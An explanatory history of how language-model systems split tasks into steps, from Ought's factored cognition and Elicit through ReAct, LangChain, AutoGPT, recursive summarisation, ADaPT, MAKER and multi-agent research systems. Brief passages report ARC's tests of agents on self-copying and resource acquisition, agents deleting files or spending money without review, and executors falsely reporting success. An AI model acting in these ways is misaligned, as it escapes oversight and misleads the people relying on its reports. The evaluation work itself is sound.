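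For adherence, they found a neater way to choose paragraphs. For each paragraph, the program measured the probability the model assigned to the answer "not mentioned in the excerpt". If the probability was low, the paragraph probably contained the answer. This raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding an expert's worked examples to the prompt then raised it to 70%, mainly by showing the model how much detail to include. On QASPER, the same two changes raised accuracy from 38% to 55% and then to 69%. Giving a model worked examples is ordinary prompting and has little to do with decomposition.

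Adding steps to the recipe could also lower accuracy. When the program had the model recheck the chosen paragraphs and discard some, accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54%. It also fell to 54% when the model first rewrote the paragraphs so that each made sense alone.

Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their recipes helped mostly by letting the model use a long text better. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a programmer can find and fix faults in a recipe, but weaker evidence that splitting up the reasoning itself improves the answers. Later models that can read a whole paper at once would probably gain less from such help.

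### Who took what from whom

| Date | Ought | Google |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Test version of a GPT-3 research assistant | |
| January 2022 | | Chain-of-thought prompting |
| April 2022 | *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* and a description of Elicit's steps | |
| May 2022 | | Least-to-most prompting |
| September 2022 | ICE and the Primer | |
| January 2023 | *Iterated Decomposition* | |

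Elicit existed before either of Google's methods, so it could have influenced them. But Ought published its work on writing such programs later, and the documented borrowing is by Ought from Google. The Primer's chapter on chain of thought cites Wei and colleagues and uses Kojima's sentence "Let's think step by step". For amplification, the Primer cites Christiano, as well as Perez's paper on splitting questions.

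*Iterated Decomposition* shows the risk of judging influence by citations alone. Reppert and colleagues list chain of thought among the ways to repair a failing step but don't cite Wei's paper. They also cite a follow-up to least-to-most prompting but not the original. Someone who had only this reference list might conclude that the chain-of-thought paper hadn't influenced Ought, but the Primer shows that it had. A missing citation in Google's papers is similarly weak evidence that Ought didn't influence them.

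When someone asked Ought in August 2022 who else was still working on factored cognition, it could name three people with an explicit interest, none of whom co-wrote the Google papers: Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI, and Uesato at DeepMind.

Other programmers did reuse ICE. *LangChain Visualizer* adapts ICE's display for LangChain, a popular library for connecting model calls, so users can see each prompt, the order of the calls and their cost. By spring 2025 about 730 people had bookmarked the adaptation on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *LangChain Visualizer*. Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer* gives 549 for ICE itself. The adaptation certainly uses Ought's code to let LangChain's users inspect their programs, but this doesn't show that LangChain took the idea of decomposition from Ought.

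A smaller library, *CITOplasm*, reused more of the content, including the Primer's sample question about a hackathon on 9 September 2022. Its documentation says it builds on ICE and criticises LangChain's ready-made chains as hard to customise. CITOplasm was meant to let programmers build patterns such as debate, amplification and verification from basic parts.

Two developers of larger tools also gave Ought feedback on *Iterated Decomposition*. Harrison Chase wrote LangChain, and Stanislas Polu wrote a similar tool called Dust. The paper lists both tools, so they already existed when it was written, and the feedback doesn't show that Ought influenced their original design.

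### From non-profit project to company

Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 and about 10,000 in August. In September 2023, Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), also called Elicit, and moved most of its staff there (Ought, 2023). Three board members with no stake in the new company, including Christiano, made the decision. Ought kept some of the shares and argued that Elicit could now raise money and grow. The new company announced $9 million in initial funding and more than 200,000 monthly users.

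In 2026 Elicit claims over 5 million users, and its search covers 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. It also automates screening and data extraction for systematic reviews, and produces reports using a similar procedure. In August it launched Research Agent, which gathers evidence from several kinds of sources and produces reports, figures and calculations. Routines, a feature added in September, has the agent look for new evidence and update earlier work. Other companies' AI agents can also use Elicit.

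Some of this is still explicit decomposition. Elicit can analyse up to 20,000 data points from 1,000 papers at once, which would fit a design that applies the same small questions to every paper. Users can choose which papers and what information a report covers, and each claim cites the sentence that supports it. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes another feature, Skills, which lets researchers write down a procedure and share it with colleagues. In its 2022 plan, Ought scheduled custom workflows of this sort for 2024.

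But Ought's original argument also required parts that people could check separately and that nobody had trained together on the final result. A written procedure guarantees neither, because an agent can follow it within one long stream of reasoning. If the underlying model is a general one that learned from outcomes, its reasoning at each step may be as hard to supervise as Ought feared. Elicit has clearly kept the idea of a visible research process, but it is less clear whether it has kept the safety property that the process was meant to provide.

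### Is Elicit a capabilities product?

Some readers of Ought's posts doubted that Elicit had much to do with safety. One wrote on an effective altruism forum that Ought's early work had tested Christiano's ideas, whereas Elicit seemed "really cool" but not very related to alignment. A co-founder of Ought replied that Elicit was a bet on decomposition, which might be a safer way to train powerful AI if it could scale as well as end-to-end training.

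In April 2022 another commenter asked whether Elicit might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought expected to reduce the overall risk by improving people's thinking about the dangers of AI and by moving machine learning towards methods that are easier to align. He accepted that Elicit would contribute something to capabilities, but argued that if it was useful enough for that to matter, it would be just as useful for safety research. He said Ought would concentrate on supporting safety researchers, and admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

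The argument works only if both kinds of researcher benefit about equally, and there was already some evidence that they didn't. A user told Ought that same month that Elicit was far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment. Much of the alignment literature is on internet forums, which Elicit didn't search, and the user had mostly stopped trying after a few searches found nothing. In Ought's favor, at least 8% of its users had ties to effective altruism or the related rationality community, where concern about AI risk is common. That share has probably fallen as the number of users has grown from 1,500 to millions.

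In the August question session, a reader raised the broader worry that a tool for high-quality reasoning could help someone plan almost anything, including military robots. Ought replied that a tool is rarely as useful for other purposes as for its intended one, and that Ought could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit. Ought did not try to keep AI companies from using it, and when Elicit announced its funding, it listed OpenAI among the companies whose researchers were users.

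## The first agent frameworks

In Elicit, Ought's engineers decided in advance which small task came next, whereas in an agent the language model decides. The model still only continues text, so it can't search the web or open a file by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that gives the model its prompts, carries out the commands it writes, and returns the results to it. An agent framework is a reusable scaffold that repeats these steps until the task is finished. The best-known early examples, ReAct, LangChain, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, appeared within about six months, starting in October 2022.

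### Milhouse in three turns

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between reasoning and acting. For factual questions, it could write three commands: search for a Wikipedia page, which returned the first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. The prompt contained six worked examples. One of them asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after:

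| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I only need to find Milhouse and see where the name comes from | Search "Milhouse" | He is a recurring character in *The Simpsons* |
| 2 | That doesn't mention the name, so I could look for "named after" | Look up "named after" | The name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
| 3 | So the answer is Richard Nixon | Finish with "Richard Nixon" | |

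The model writes the thoughts and actions, and the program supplies the observations. It has to interrupt the model after each action, because otherwise the model would probably go on to invent a search result. In simplified form:

```
history = worked examples + question
repeat:
    text = model(history)
    if text contains "finish": return the answer
    result = run the action in text
    history = history + text + result
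```

In Yao's notation, an agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of all its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set $\mathcal{A}$. ReAct enlarges this set to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all text the model could write. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, so the model can read it at the next step, but it has no effect outside the program and produces no observation.

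### Did the thoughts help?

ReAct's results on factual questions were modest. The largest PaLM model answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly with ReAct and 29.4% with chain of thought, which had no access to Wikipedia. On FEVER, a test of whether Wikipedia supports a given claim, the model scored 60.9% with ReAct and 56.3% with chain of thought.

Yao and colleagues looked for errors in 200 HotpotQA attempts. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain of thought's, and sometimes involved repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from using ReAct first and, if it ran out of steps, taking a majority vote among 21 chains of thought.

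The gains were larger in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it in a drawer. With its best prompts, ReAct finished 71% of the games. The model finished 45% with the best prompts that had actions but no thoughts, and a system trained on 100,000 demonstrations for each type of chore finished 37%.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. According to its experiments, the performance came from worked examples that closely resembled the test task, not from alternating thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even using synonyms in the examples could make the method perform worse. Yao's prompts did use examples of the same type of chore as the test, but the same examples did much worse without the thoughts. Similarity alone can't explain that difference,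 so the thoughts probably helped somehow.

### ReAct's sources

Yao and colleagues start from psychology, citing Lev Vygotsky and others on inner speech and describing a cook who notices that there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce. They say they build on Inner Monologue, a 2022 robotics project that fed descriptions of the robot's surroundings back into the prompt. They also discuss chain-of-thought prompting, least-to-most prompting and scratchpads. They cite nothing by Ought or Christiano, and nothing on factored cognition, HCH or amplification.

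There is one weak link to safety research. Yao and colleagues cite *WebGPT* (2021), in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web. Jeff Wu, who had helped Ought with GPT-2, co-authored *WebGPT*, which cites "AI safety via debate". But Yao and colleagues mention WebGPT mostly as a contrast, because it needed expensive human feedback and did not model the reasoning explicitly. If WebGPT influenced ReAct, it was more likely through its use of browsing than through an idea about decomposition.

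Another experiment in the ReAct paper resembles iterated amplification more closely than the ReAct loop does. Yao and colleagues kept 3,000 ReAct runs that ended in correct answers and trained smaller models to imitate them. The trained 8-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed the 62-billion-parameter version using any of the prompting methods. But they credit the approach to Zelikman, and like him they used known answers to choose the runs, while amplification doesn't rely on known answers.

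### LangChain and the meetups

Harrison Chase announced LangChain on 24 October 2022. In *The Point of LangChain*, a 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he said he had been about to leave his job and was going to meetups, where he noticed that people working with language models kept building the same things. He turned the common parts into a library as a side project. At first it did little more than fill in prompt templates.

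LangChain distinguishes chains, in which the programmer fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model chooses which tools to use and when. The first release had three ready-made programs: a web-browsing agent by Nat Friedman, a program that made up for GPT-3's poor arithmetic, and self-ask. Chase said all three came from open-source or academic examples, because start-ups wouldn't show him their code. Self-ask brought question decomposition, a technique from question-answering research, into LangChain's first release.

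Chase evidently knew of Ought's work soon afterwards, if not before. By 5 November, LangChain's *Glossary* (2022) listed Ought's Primer as a resource on "Prompt Chaining", along with the papers *PromptChainer* and *Language Model Cascades*. The glossary's introduction says it refers readers to sources where a concept "was first introduced". The Primer was the latest of the three, so it can't have introduced prompt chaining, and the entry is better evidence that the developers had read the Primer than that they got the idea from it. The glossary also cites Reynolds and McDonell, whose paper credited Robertson's "amplify" experiment, but it cites them for a different idea, framing a prompt as, say, a conversation between a teacher and a student.

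In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase gives the same account of meetups and common patterns. He doesn't mention Ought, factored cognition or amplification.

Ought's influence on LangChain is clearer in how developers inspect a run. LangChain's *Tracing* (January 2023) announced a built-in display of every step with its inputs and outputs. LangChain acknowledged "great work already" in ICE and in *LangChain Visualizer*, the adaptation of ICE for LangChain's users. LangChain thus credited Ought with an earlier tool of the same kind, but didn't say it had copied that tool.

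Letting developers inspect model calls later became a large part of LangChain's business. Chase writes that these calls kept going wrong, mostly because the model had the wrong context, so developers needed to see what it had received. The company's commercial product, LangSmith, went into testing in mid-2023. By LangChain's third anniversary, investors valued the company at $1.25 billion, and developers were downloading the library 80 million times a month. Chase rebuilt the library for that anniversary around the tool-calling loop, which he describes as "now synonymous with 'agents'".

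### Chains from crowdsourcing

The term "chaining" in LangChain's glossary comes from a different group of researchers, who study how people use computers. *AI Chains* defines chaining as breaking a task into steps that separate runs of a model can complete, with the output of one step going into the next. Wu, Terry, Cai and four colleagues followed it with *PromptChainer* (2022).

The main example in "AI Chains" is a blunt review of a presentation, which the model has to rewrite in a friendlier tone with concrete suggestions. With a single prompt, the model wrote a vague paragraph that offered no suggestions for some of the problems. In the chained version, the first step extracted three problems from the review, such as too much text on the slides. The next step listed suggestions for each problem without seeing the others, as in factored cognition. The last step wrote the paragraph from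 the problems and suggestions, without seeing the original review.

Wu and colleagues had 20 people do tasks with and without chaining, and the results were better with chaining about 82% of the time. Participants could also edit what passed between the steps and test a single step. Chaining made the model's work easier to follow and control, which is close to what Ought wanted. But Wu and colleagues warned that splitting can harm a task whose parts depend on one another. For example, if a speaker is too quiet and doesn't engage the audience, it may be better to keep the two problems together.

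"AI Chains" reviewed 73 existing demonstrations of language models to find operations that might work as steps. It credits crowdsourcing for the overall design but divides work for a different reason. Crowd workflows divide work because people get tired and have little time, whereas a model needs smaller tasks because it reasons poorly over several steps and tends to repeat itself in long texts.

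Carrie Cai also links *AI Chains* to crowdsourcing. In 2016 she co-wrote *Chain Reactions*, a paper on how the order of small tasks affects the people who do them. The inventors' own account, their citations and Cai's earlier work make the link to crowdsourcing much better documented than any link between Ought and ReAct or LangChain's first release. The discussion of earlier work in *AI Chains* cites Reynolds and McDonell but doesn't mention Ought or amplification.

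### Cascades, and a conversation with Stuhlmüller

In July 2022 a group at Google tried to describe all these methods in one language. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treat each text that a model writes as a random variable. In a chain of thought, a question $Q$ leads to a thought $T$ and then to an answer $A$, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the thoughts that could precede it:

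$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_T p(A \mid Q, T)\, p(T \mid Q)$$

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so people use one likely thought, or sample several and take the most common answer. The notation also makes it easy to specify what information a step receives. For example, isolating a worker would mean removing $Q$ from the right-hand side of the bar.

In their one experiment, two copies of LaMDA played twenty questions. "Alice" knew the word and "Bob" had to guess it. To keep the word hidden from Bob, the program replaced it with "concept" whenever Alice gave it away. Bob guessed 11 of the 40 words, including "apple" and "shoes" but not "global poverty".

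Dohan and colleagues cite nothing by Ought, though they do cite a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. The report is about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. They also thank Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, and an Alex Gray for helpful discussions. Gray is probably the person Ought named that August as interested in factored cognition. So there was direct contact between Ought and Google, and six of the paper's 12 co-authors had worked on scratchpads. But the contact may not have been about factored cognition, because Stuhlmüller's earlier academic work was on probabilistic programming, the subject of the paper. It also appears in the record too late to explain scratchpads or chain of thought.

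The cascades paper is also connected to *AI Chains*. Its acknowledgements include Wu and Terry, and *AI Chains* had thanked David Dohan and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the cascades paper. Reppert and colleagues at Ought later listed the cascades paper and both chaining papers as related work, so by January 2023 each group could have learned from the others.

### Programs that hide information

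*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar et al., 2023) comes closer to factored cognition than any of the agent frameworks. It proposes splitting a problem repeatedly until a single model call can solve each piece. The program, rather than the model, keeps track of progress, and each call gets only the information its step needs. The paper notes that robotics systems like Inner Monologue instead give the model all of the context.

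One example question is whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests. The program first picks the ten most relevant paragraphs from a large collection. It then generates one reasoning step at a time, using a single paragraph for each: who the band's members are, that they aren't police officers, and that they therefore couldn't make lawful arrests. To choose between possible steps, the program measures how much the paragraph and the question each raise a step's probability, and favours steps that depend on both.

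The program answered 66.4% of such yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. When Schlag and colleagues gave the model the relevant facts, it scored 81.3% without written reasoning and 81.1% with it. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the facts, as it had been for Ought in *Iterated Decomposition*.

Schlag and colleagues cite Ought's work, but only for ICE, as a tool for viewing what a program did. They also cite the question-splitting paper by Perez and colleagues and a 2021 system, built by Jeff Wu and others at OpenAI, that summarises books piece by piece. They name a different inspiration, a 2015 report by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which one neural network learns to query another. Schmidhuber also co-wrote their paper, so a reader might discount the credit a little. Even so, citing Ought for a viewing tool is weak evidence that the general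 design came from Ought.

### A to-do list that never ends

BabyAGI and AutoGPT brought agents to a much wider public in the spring of 2023. BabyAGI, a short script by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, takes an objective and keeps a list of tasks. One call to the model carries out the first task, a second uses the result to add new tasks, and a third prioritizes the list. The cycle then repeats.

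If the objective is to choose a gym, the first task might be to list the gyms nearby. The second call could use the result to add "compare prices" and "check opening hours", and the third might move "check opening hours" to the top because the user works nights. The program saves each result in a searchable store, and later tasks get the few saved results that seem most relevant.

This looks more like factored cognition than ReAct does, because the call that compares prices doesn't need to include everything that came before. But each call gets the overall objective. Unlike in HCH, no step combines the results into a final answer. The results go into the store, and new tasks keep arriving.

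AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, is closer to ReAct. At every turn the model writes its thoughts, a short plan and a criticism of itself, then one command, such as a web search or a change to a file. The plan serves as a to-do list, which the model keeps in its own text and revises as it goes. The model can also start other agents and give them tasks.

Nakajima named LangChain in the title of his announcement, so there is a very weak link from Ought's Primer through LangChain's glossary to BabyAGI. Office workers also write and reorder to-do lists, so Nakajima could have given a model one without having read about factored cognition. Excitement about both projects faded fairly quickly. Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents* suggests that they may have marked a peak in the hype.

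### Agents built to be tested

Some people from the amplification and debate research built agents. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, founded ARC Evals as a project within Christiano's ARC. It is now an independent organisation called METR. The group wanted to know whether a model could become dangerous if someone gave it tools, and it built agents because testing a chatbot without tools would have underestimated the danger.

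ARC tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, using a simple loop that, according to OpenAI's report, let the model run code, reason in a chain of thought, and delegate to copies of itself. Delegating to copies is the central idea of HCH. People who knew HCH well were now using that idea in an agent, but ReAct and LangChain were already about five months old.

The group published a fuller account later that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers warned that this didn't rule out much better results from the next generation of models, and they expected that further training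 of the existing models could already produce considerably more capable agents.

Their paper appeared too late to influence the original versions of any of the four frameworks. The few lines about ARC's loop in OpenAI's report came out about two weeks before BabyAGI and AutoGPT, so they could in principle have been a source for those two, but ReAct and LangChain had already provided a loop with tools by then. Chase attributes LangChain's later redesigns to complaints from users who wanted more control.

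### One agent that sees everything

Unlike factored cognition, ReAct gives every call the whole history. This helps because a game in ALFWorld can take more than 50 actions, and an agent without a record of which drawers it has opened will open them again. But a mistake or a misleading search result also stays in the history, where it can affect every later step.

Ought's film-review judges checked the steps, but these agents can run without anyone doing so. A ReAct agent acts on its own thoughts immediately. Yao and colleagues tried intervening in a failed ALFWorld game. A person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. They thought this was promising for alignment and left a proper study for later. AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command by default, but users could switch this off, and approving a command doesn't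 mean checking the reasoning behind it.

Ought's workers only returned answers, so a bad answer did no harm until somebody relied on it. An agent, however, can delete a file or spend money before anyone has read its reasoning. Yao and colleagues recognised this danger and limited their agents to Wikipedia, a text game and a simulated shop.

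## Recursive language-model systems

A ReAct agent works through its whole task by itself, whereas everyone in HCH can delegate parts of a question to others. Several systems developed after HCH have had language models delegate in this way, and one of the earliest came from people who had proposed the idea. OpenAI's alignment team, managed by Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, published it in September 2021, four months before Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting.

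### Summaries of summaries

The team wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. These averaged more than 100,000 words, and the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. People had a similar problem, because anyone who writes or judges a summary of a novel normally has to read the novel first. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that collecting training data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example as their method. (The first author is the Jeff Wu who had worked with Ought.)

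In their method, a program cuts the book into passages and the model summarises each one, usually to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The program joins about ten of these summaries, and the same model summarises the result. This repeats until one summary is left. If every round shortened the text tenfold, a novel of 100,000 words would shrink to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. Each call also includes as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as fit, so the calls are less isolated than Ought's workers were.

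People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better of two summaries by the model, which took about a third as long as writing one, and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the bottom level, this text consisted of other summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book.

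For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. On a scale from 1 to 7, just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. Training on only the first part of the tree (one higher-level summary and the passages below it) worked about as well as training on the whole tree.

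Nothing in the procedure catches a mistake before it moves up the tree, and summaries of whole books scored lower than the model's summaries of any of the separate pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it meant marriage. Ought's judges had made the same kind of mistake with short quotations from film reviews. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method could miss themes that build up through details too small to appear in any chapter's summary. The tree does help readers find errors afterwards, since they can trace a doubtful claim down to the original passage.

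Wu and colleagues explicitly credit safety research, calling their approach "directly inspired" by the 2018 amplification paper and a related proposal by Leike. They describe it as a specific form of iterated amplification in which a program splits the task and training starts with the smallest pieces. They cite Ought on the open question of which natural tasks people can split up. Christiano and Leike were co-authors, so this account of the influence comes from the inventors themselves, which makes it strong evidence. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) likewise presented the project as a test of alignment techniques.

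"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" left out one part of Christiano's scheme, which was to train a single model to do the whole task directly. Such a model would have needed to read an entire book at once. It would also have saved little computation, because most of the work is at the bottom of the tree of subtasks.

### Splitting only after a failure

OpenAI's program cut up every long text, whether or not the model needed the help. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, had a model attempt the task first and split it only if the attempt failed:

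```
adapt(task, depth):
    if the executor completes the task: return success
    if depth = maximum depth: return failure
    steps, logic = ask the planner to split the task
    run adapt(step, depth + 1) on the steps, following the logic
```

The executor is a ReAct agent that receives a short description of its task and examples of basic skills. It ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed". The planner is another call to a model, which writes a few steps, typically three to five, and joins them with AND if all must succeed or OR if one is enough. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk and the executor can't find a mug, the planner may split "find a mug" into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet. The program skips the cabinet if the first search succeeds.

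Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on the household game ALFWorld, a simulated shop, and TextCraft, a game they built in which players make objects from ingredients that they may have to make first:

| Method | ALFWorld | Shop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| A fixed plan, then ReAct on each step | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Reflexion (retrying the whole task with written feedback) | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
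| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Reflexion used a comparable number of model calls, so extra calls alone don't explain ADaPT's lead. On the shopping task, making a fixed plan in advance worked worse than making no plan. TextCraft suits ADaPT unusually well because its recipes are already trees of subtasks. Even there, ADaPT's success rate fell from 78.2% on recipes two levels deep to 38.7% on recipes three levels deep, though ReAct's rates were only 26.9% and 1.8%.

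The system's weak point is its reliance on the executor's own report of success. If the executor wrongly writes "task completed", the system never calls the planner. In these games the report was usually correct, helped by the game's feedback after each action. Prasad and colleagues warn that models' self-assessments may be less reliable on other tasks, which might need an external check.

Tushar Khot co-authored the ADaPT paper, which describes ADaPT as an extension of his decomposed prompting. It lists Perez's 2020 paper on splitting questions alongside work by Talmor and Berant and by Min. It also presents ADaPT as part of a long tradition of hierarchical planning in AI, including 1994 research on planners that break tasks down using a hand-written library. It does not cite the amplification paper, so its only visible link to Christiano is again a citation of someone who cited him.

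### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task into more steps creates more chances for error. By Gwern's formula, if each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, they all succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, the chance that every step succeeds is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. An even chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 million per step.

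*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that overcame this by voting on every step. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1$ = 1,048,575 moves. Each model call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns one move and the new position.

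For each move, the program keeps asking the model until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. To see why this helps, suppose there is only one possible wrong answer. The right answer might win with $a + k$ votes to $a$, which happens in any particular order with probability $p^{a+k}(1-p)^a$. If every vote went the other way, the wrong answer would win instead, with probability $(1-p)^{a+k}p^a$. The second probability is always $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times the first, whatever $a$ is, so the right answer wins with probability

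$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error:

| Lead required ($k$) | 90% correct per vote | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | almost 0 | 98.9% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 97.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

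If each call gets a move right 99% of the time, requiring one more vote of lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The cost per step therefore grows very slowly with the length of the task. But this works only if each vote is on a small piece of the task. If one call had to make 1,000 moves with the same accuracy per move, two calls would seldom agree on all of them, and by Meyerson's formula the whole puzzle would cost about 23,000 times as much.

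Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, with a required lead of three votes. It completed all the moves correctly.

The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most likely one and that errors are independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Some steps in the full run were still much harder than average, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these tended to come from reasoning that had gone wrong. The error rate was around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

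Voting would not have made Ought's film-review experiment succeed, because the judges of a step all saw the same few quotations and were likely to make the same mistake. Voting is also harder to apply to book summaries, since two good summaries of a chapter almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model to identify which answers mean the same thing.

MAKER's calls are isolated enough from one another to count as factored cognition, but the system isn't recursive. Its million calls run in a single sequence, and people supplied both the steps and the strategy. Zhou and colleagues had found that most of the difficulty in school maths problems lies in splitting them into steps, which MAKER doesn't have to do. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to know whether models can carry out very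 long procedures. They trace the method to error correction in computing, statistical tests that stop once the evidence is strong enough, and the gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability.

### Keeping the text outside the model

A month later, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model itself write the program that splits the user's input. Their scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code that can search the text, cut it up and call a model on any of the pieces. The scaffold returns the beginning of whatever the code prints, and the model writes more code until it puts an answer in a variable named "Final".

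For example, the input might be a list of thousands of questions, and the task might be to count how many are about places. The model could write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to another call for labelling, then add up the labels with ordinary code. Each call would see only its 50 questions and an instruction. Because the calls are inside a loop, a few lines of code can start thousands of them, whereas AutoGPT had to write out each delegated task separately.

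At a recursion depth of 1, these are ordinary model calls. At greater depths each gets a Python session of its own and can make further calls, much as in HCH. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini below:

| System | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting | Comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
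| Depth 0 (code but no further model calls) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research task because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, were too long for it. Most of the improvement on the first two tasks came from keeping the text outside the prompt, without any delegation. Delegation helped more when the answer depended on nearly every line, and only the task of comparing all pairs improved much with more than one level of it. On questions about code, Qwen3-Coder, an open Chinese model, scored 66 without delegation and 56 with one level of it. So the results are strong evidence for letting a model handle long text through code, but mixed evidence for recursion. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* found a similar pattern.

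The basic algorithm does not separately check what the further calls return. If a call mislabels a question, the count will be wrong unless the model writes code to check the label.

Zhang and colleagues name reasoning models as their inspiration and compare their system with coding agents and earlier ways of delegating to subagents. They cite the book-summary paper, which Christiano co-wrote, as one of the methods that handle long text for a particular task. This citation link to Christiano is more direct than ADaPT's, but a passing citation is little evidence of where the idea came from.

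*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design with stricter isolation. The model opens a separate context for a subproblem, works on it using only that context, and passes back only the answer. Ought gave its workers almost the same rules, except that they could also pass pointers to longer texts.

### Teams of agents

AI companies' own products delegate less strictly. In the research system Anthropic described in 2025, a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, which work in parallel and report back. Each subagent gets an objective, an answer format, and guidance on tools and sources, according to the description Willison quotes. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

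The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work, regardless of how the system divided it.

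Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, argued against such teams. In its example, retold in The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, a team is asked to copy the game Flappy Bird. One subagent makes a background in the style of Super Mario and another makes a bird that doesn't match it. Each followed its instructions without knowing which game it was copying. Anthropic itself thought that tasks with many dependencies, including most coding, were a poor fit for teams at the time. It later had more success with code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents working on shared files wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, at a cost of $20,000.

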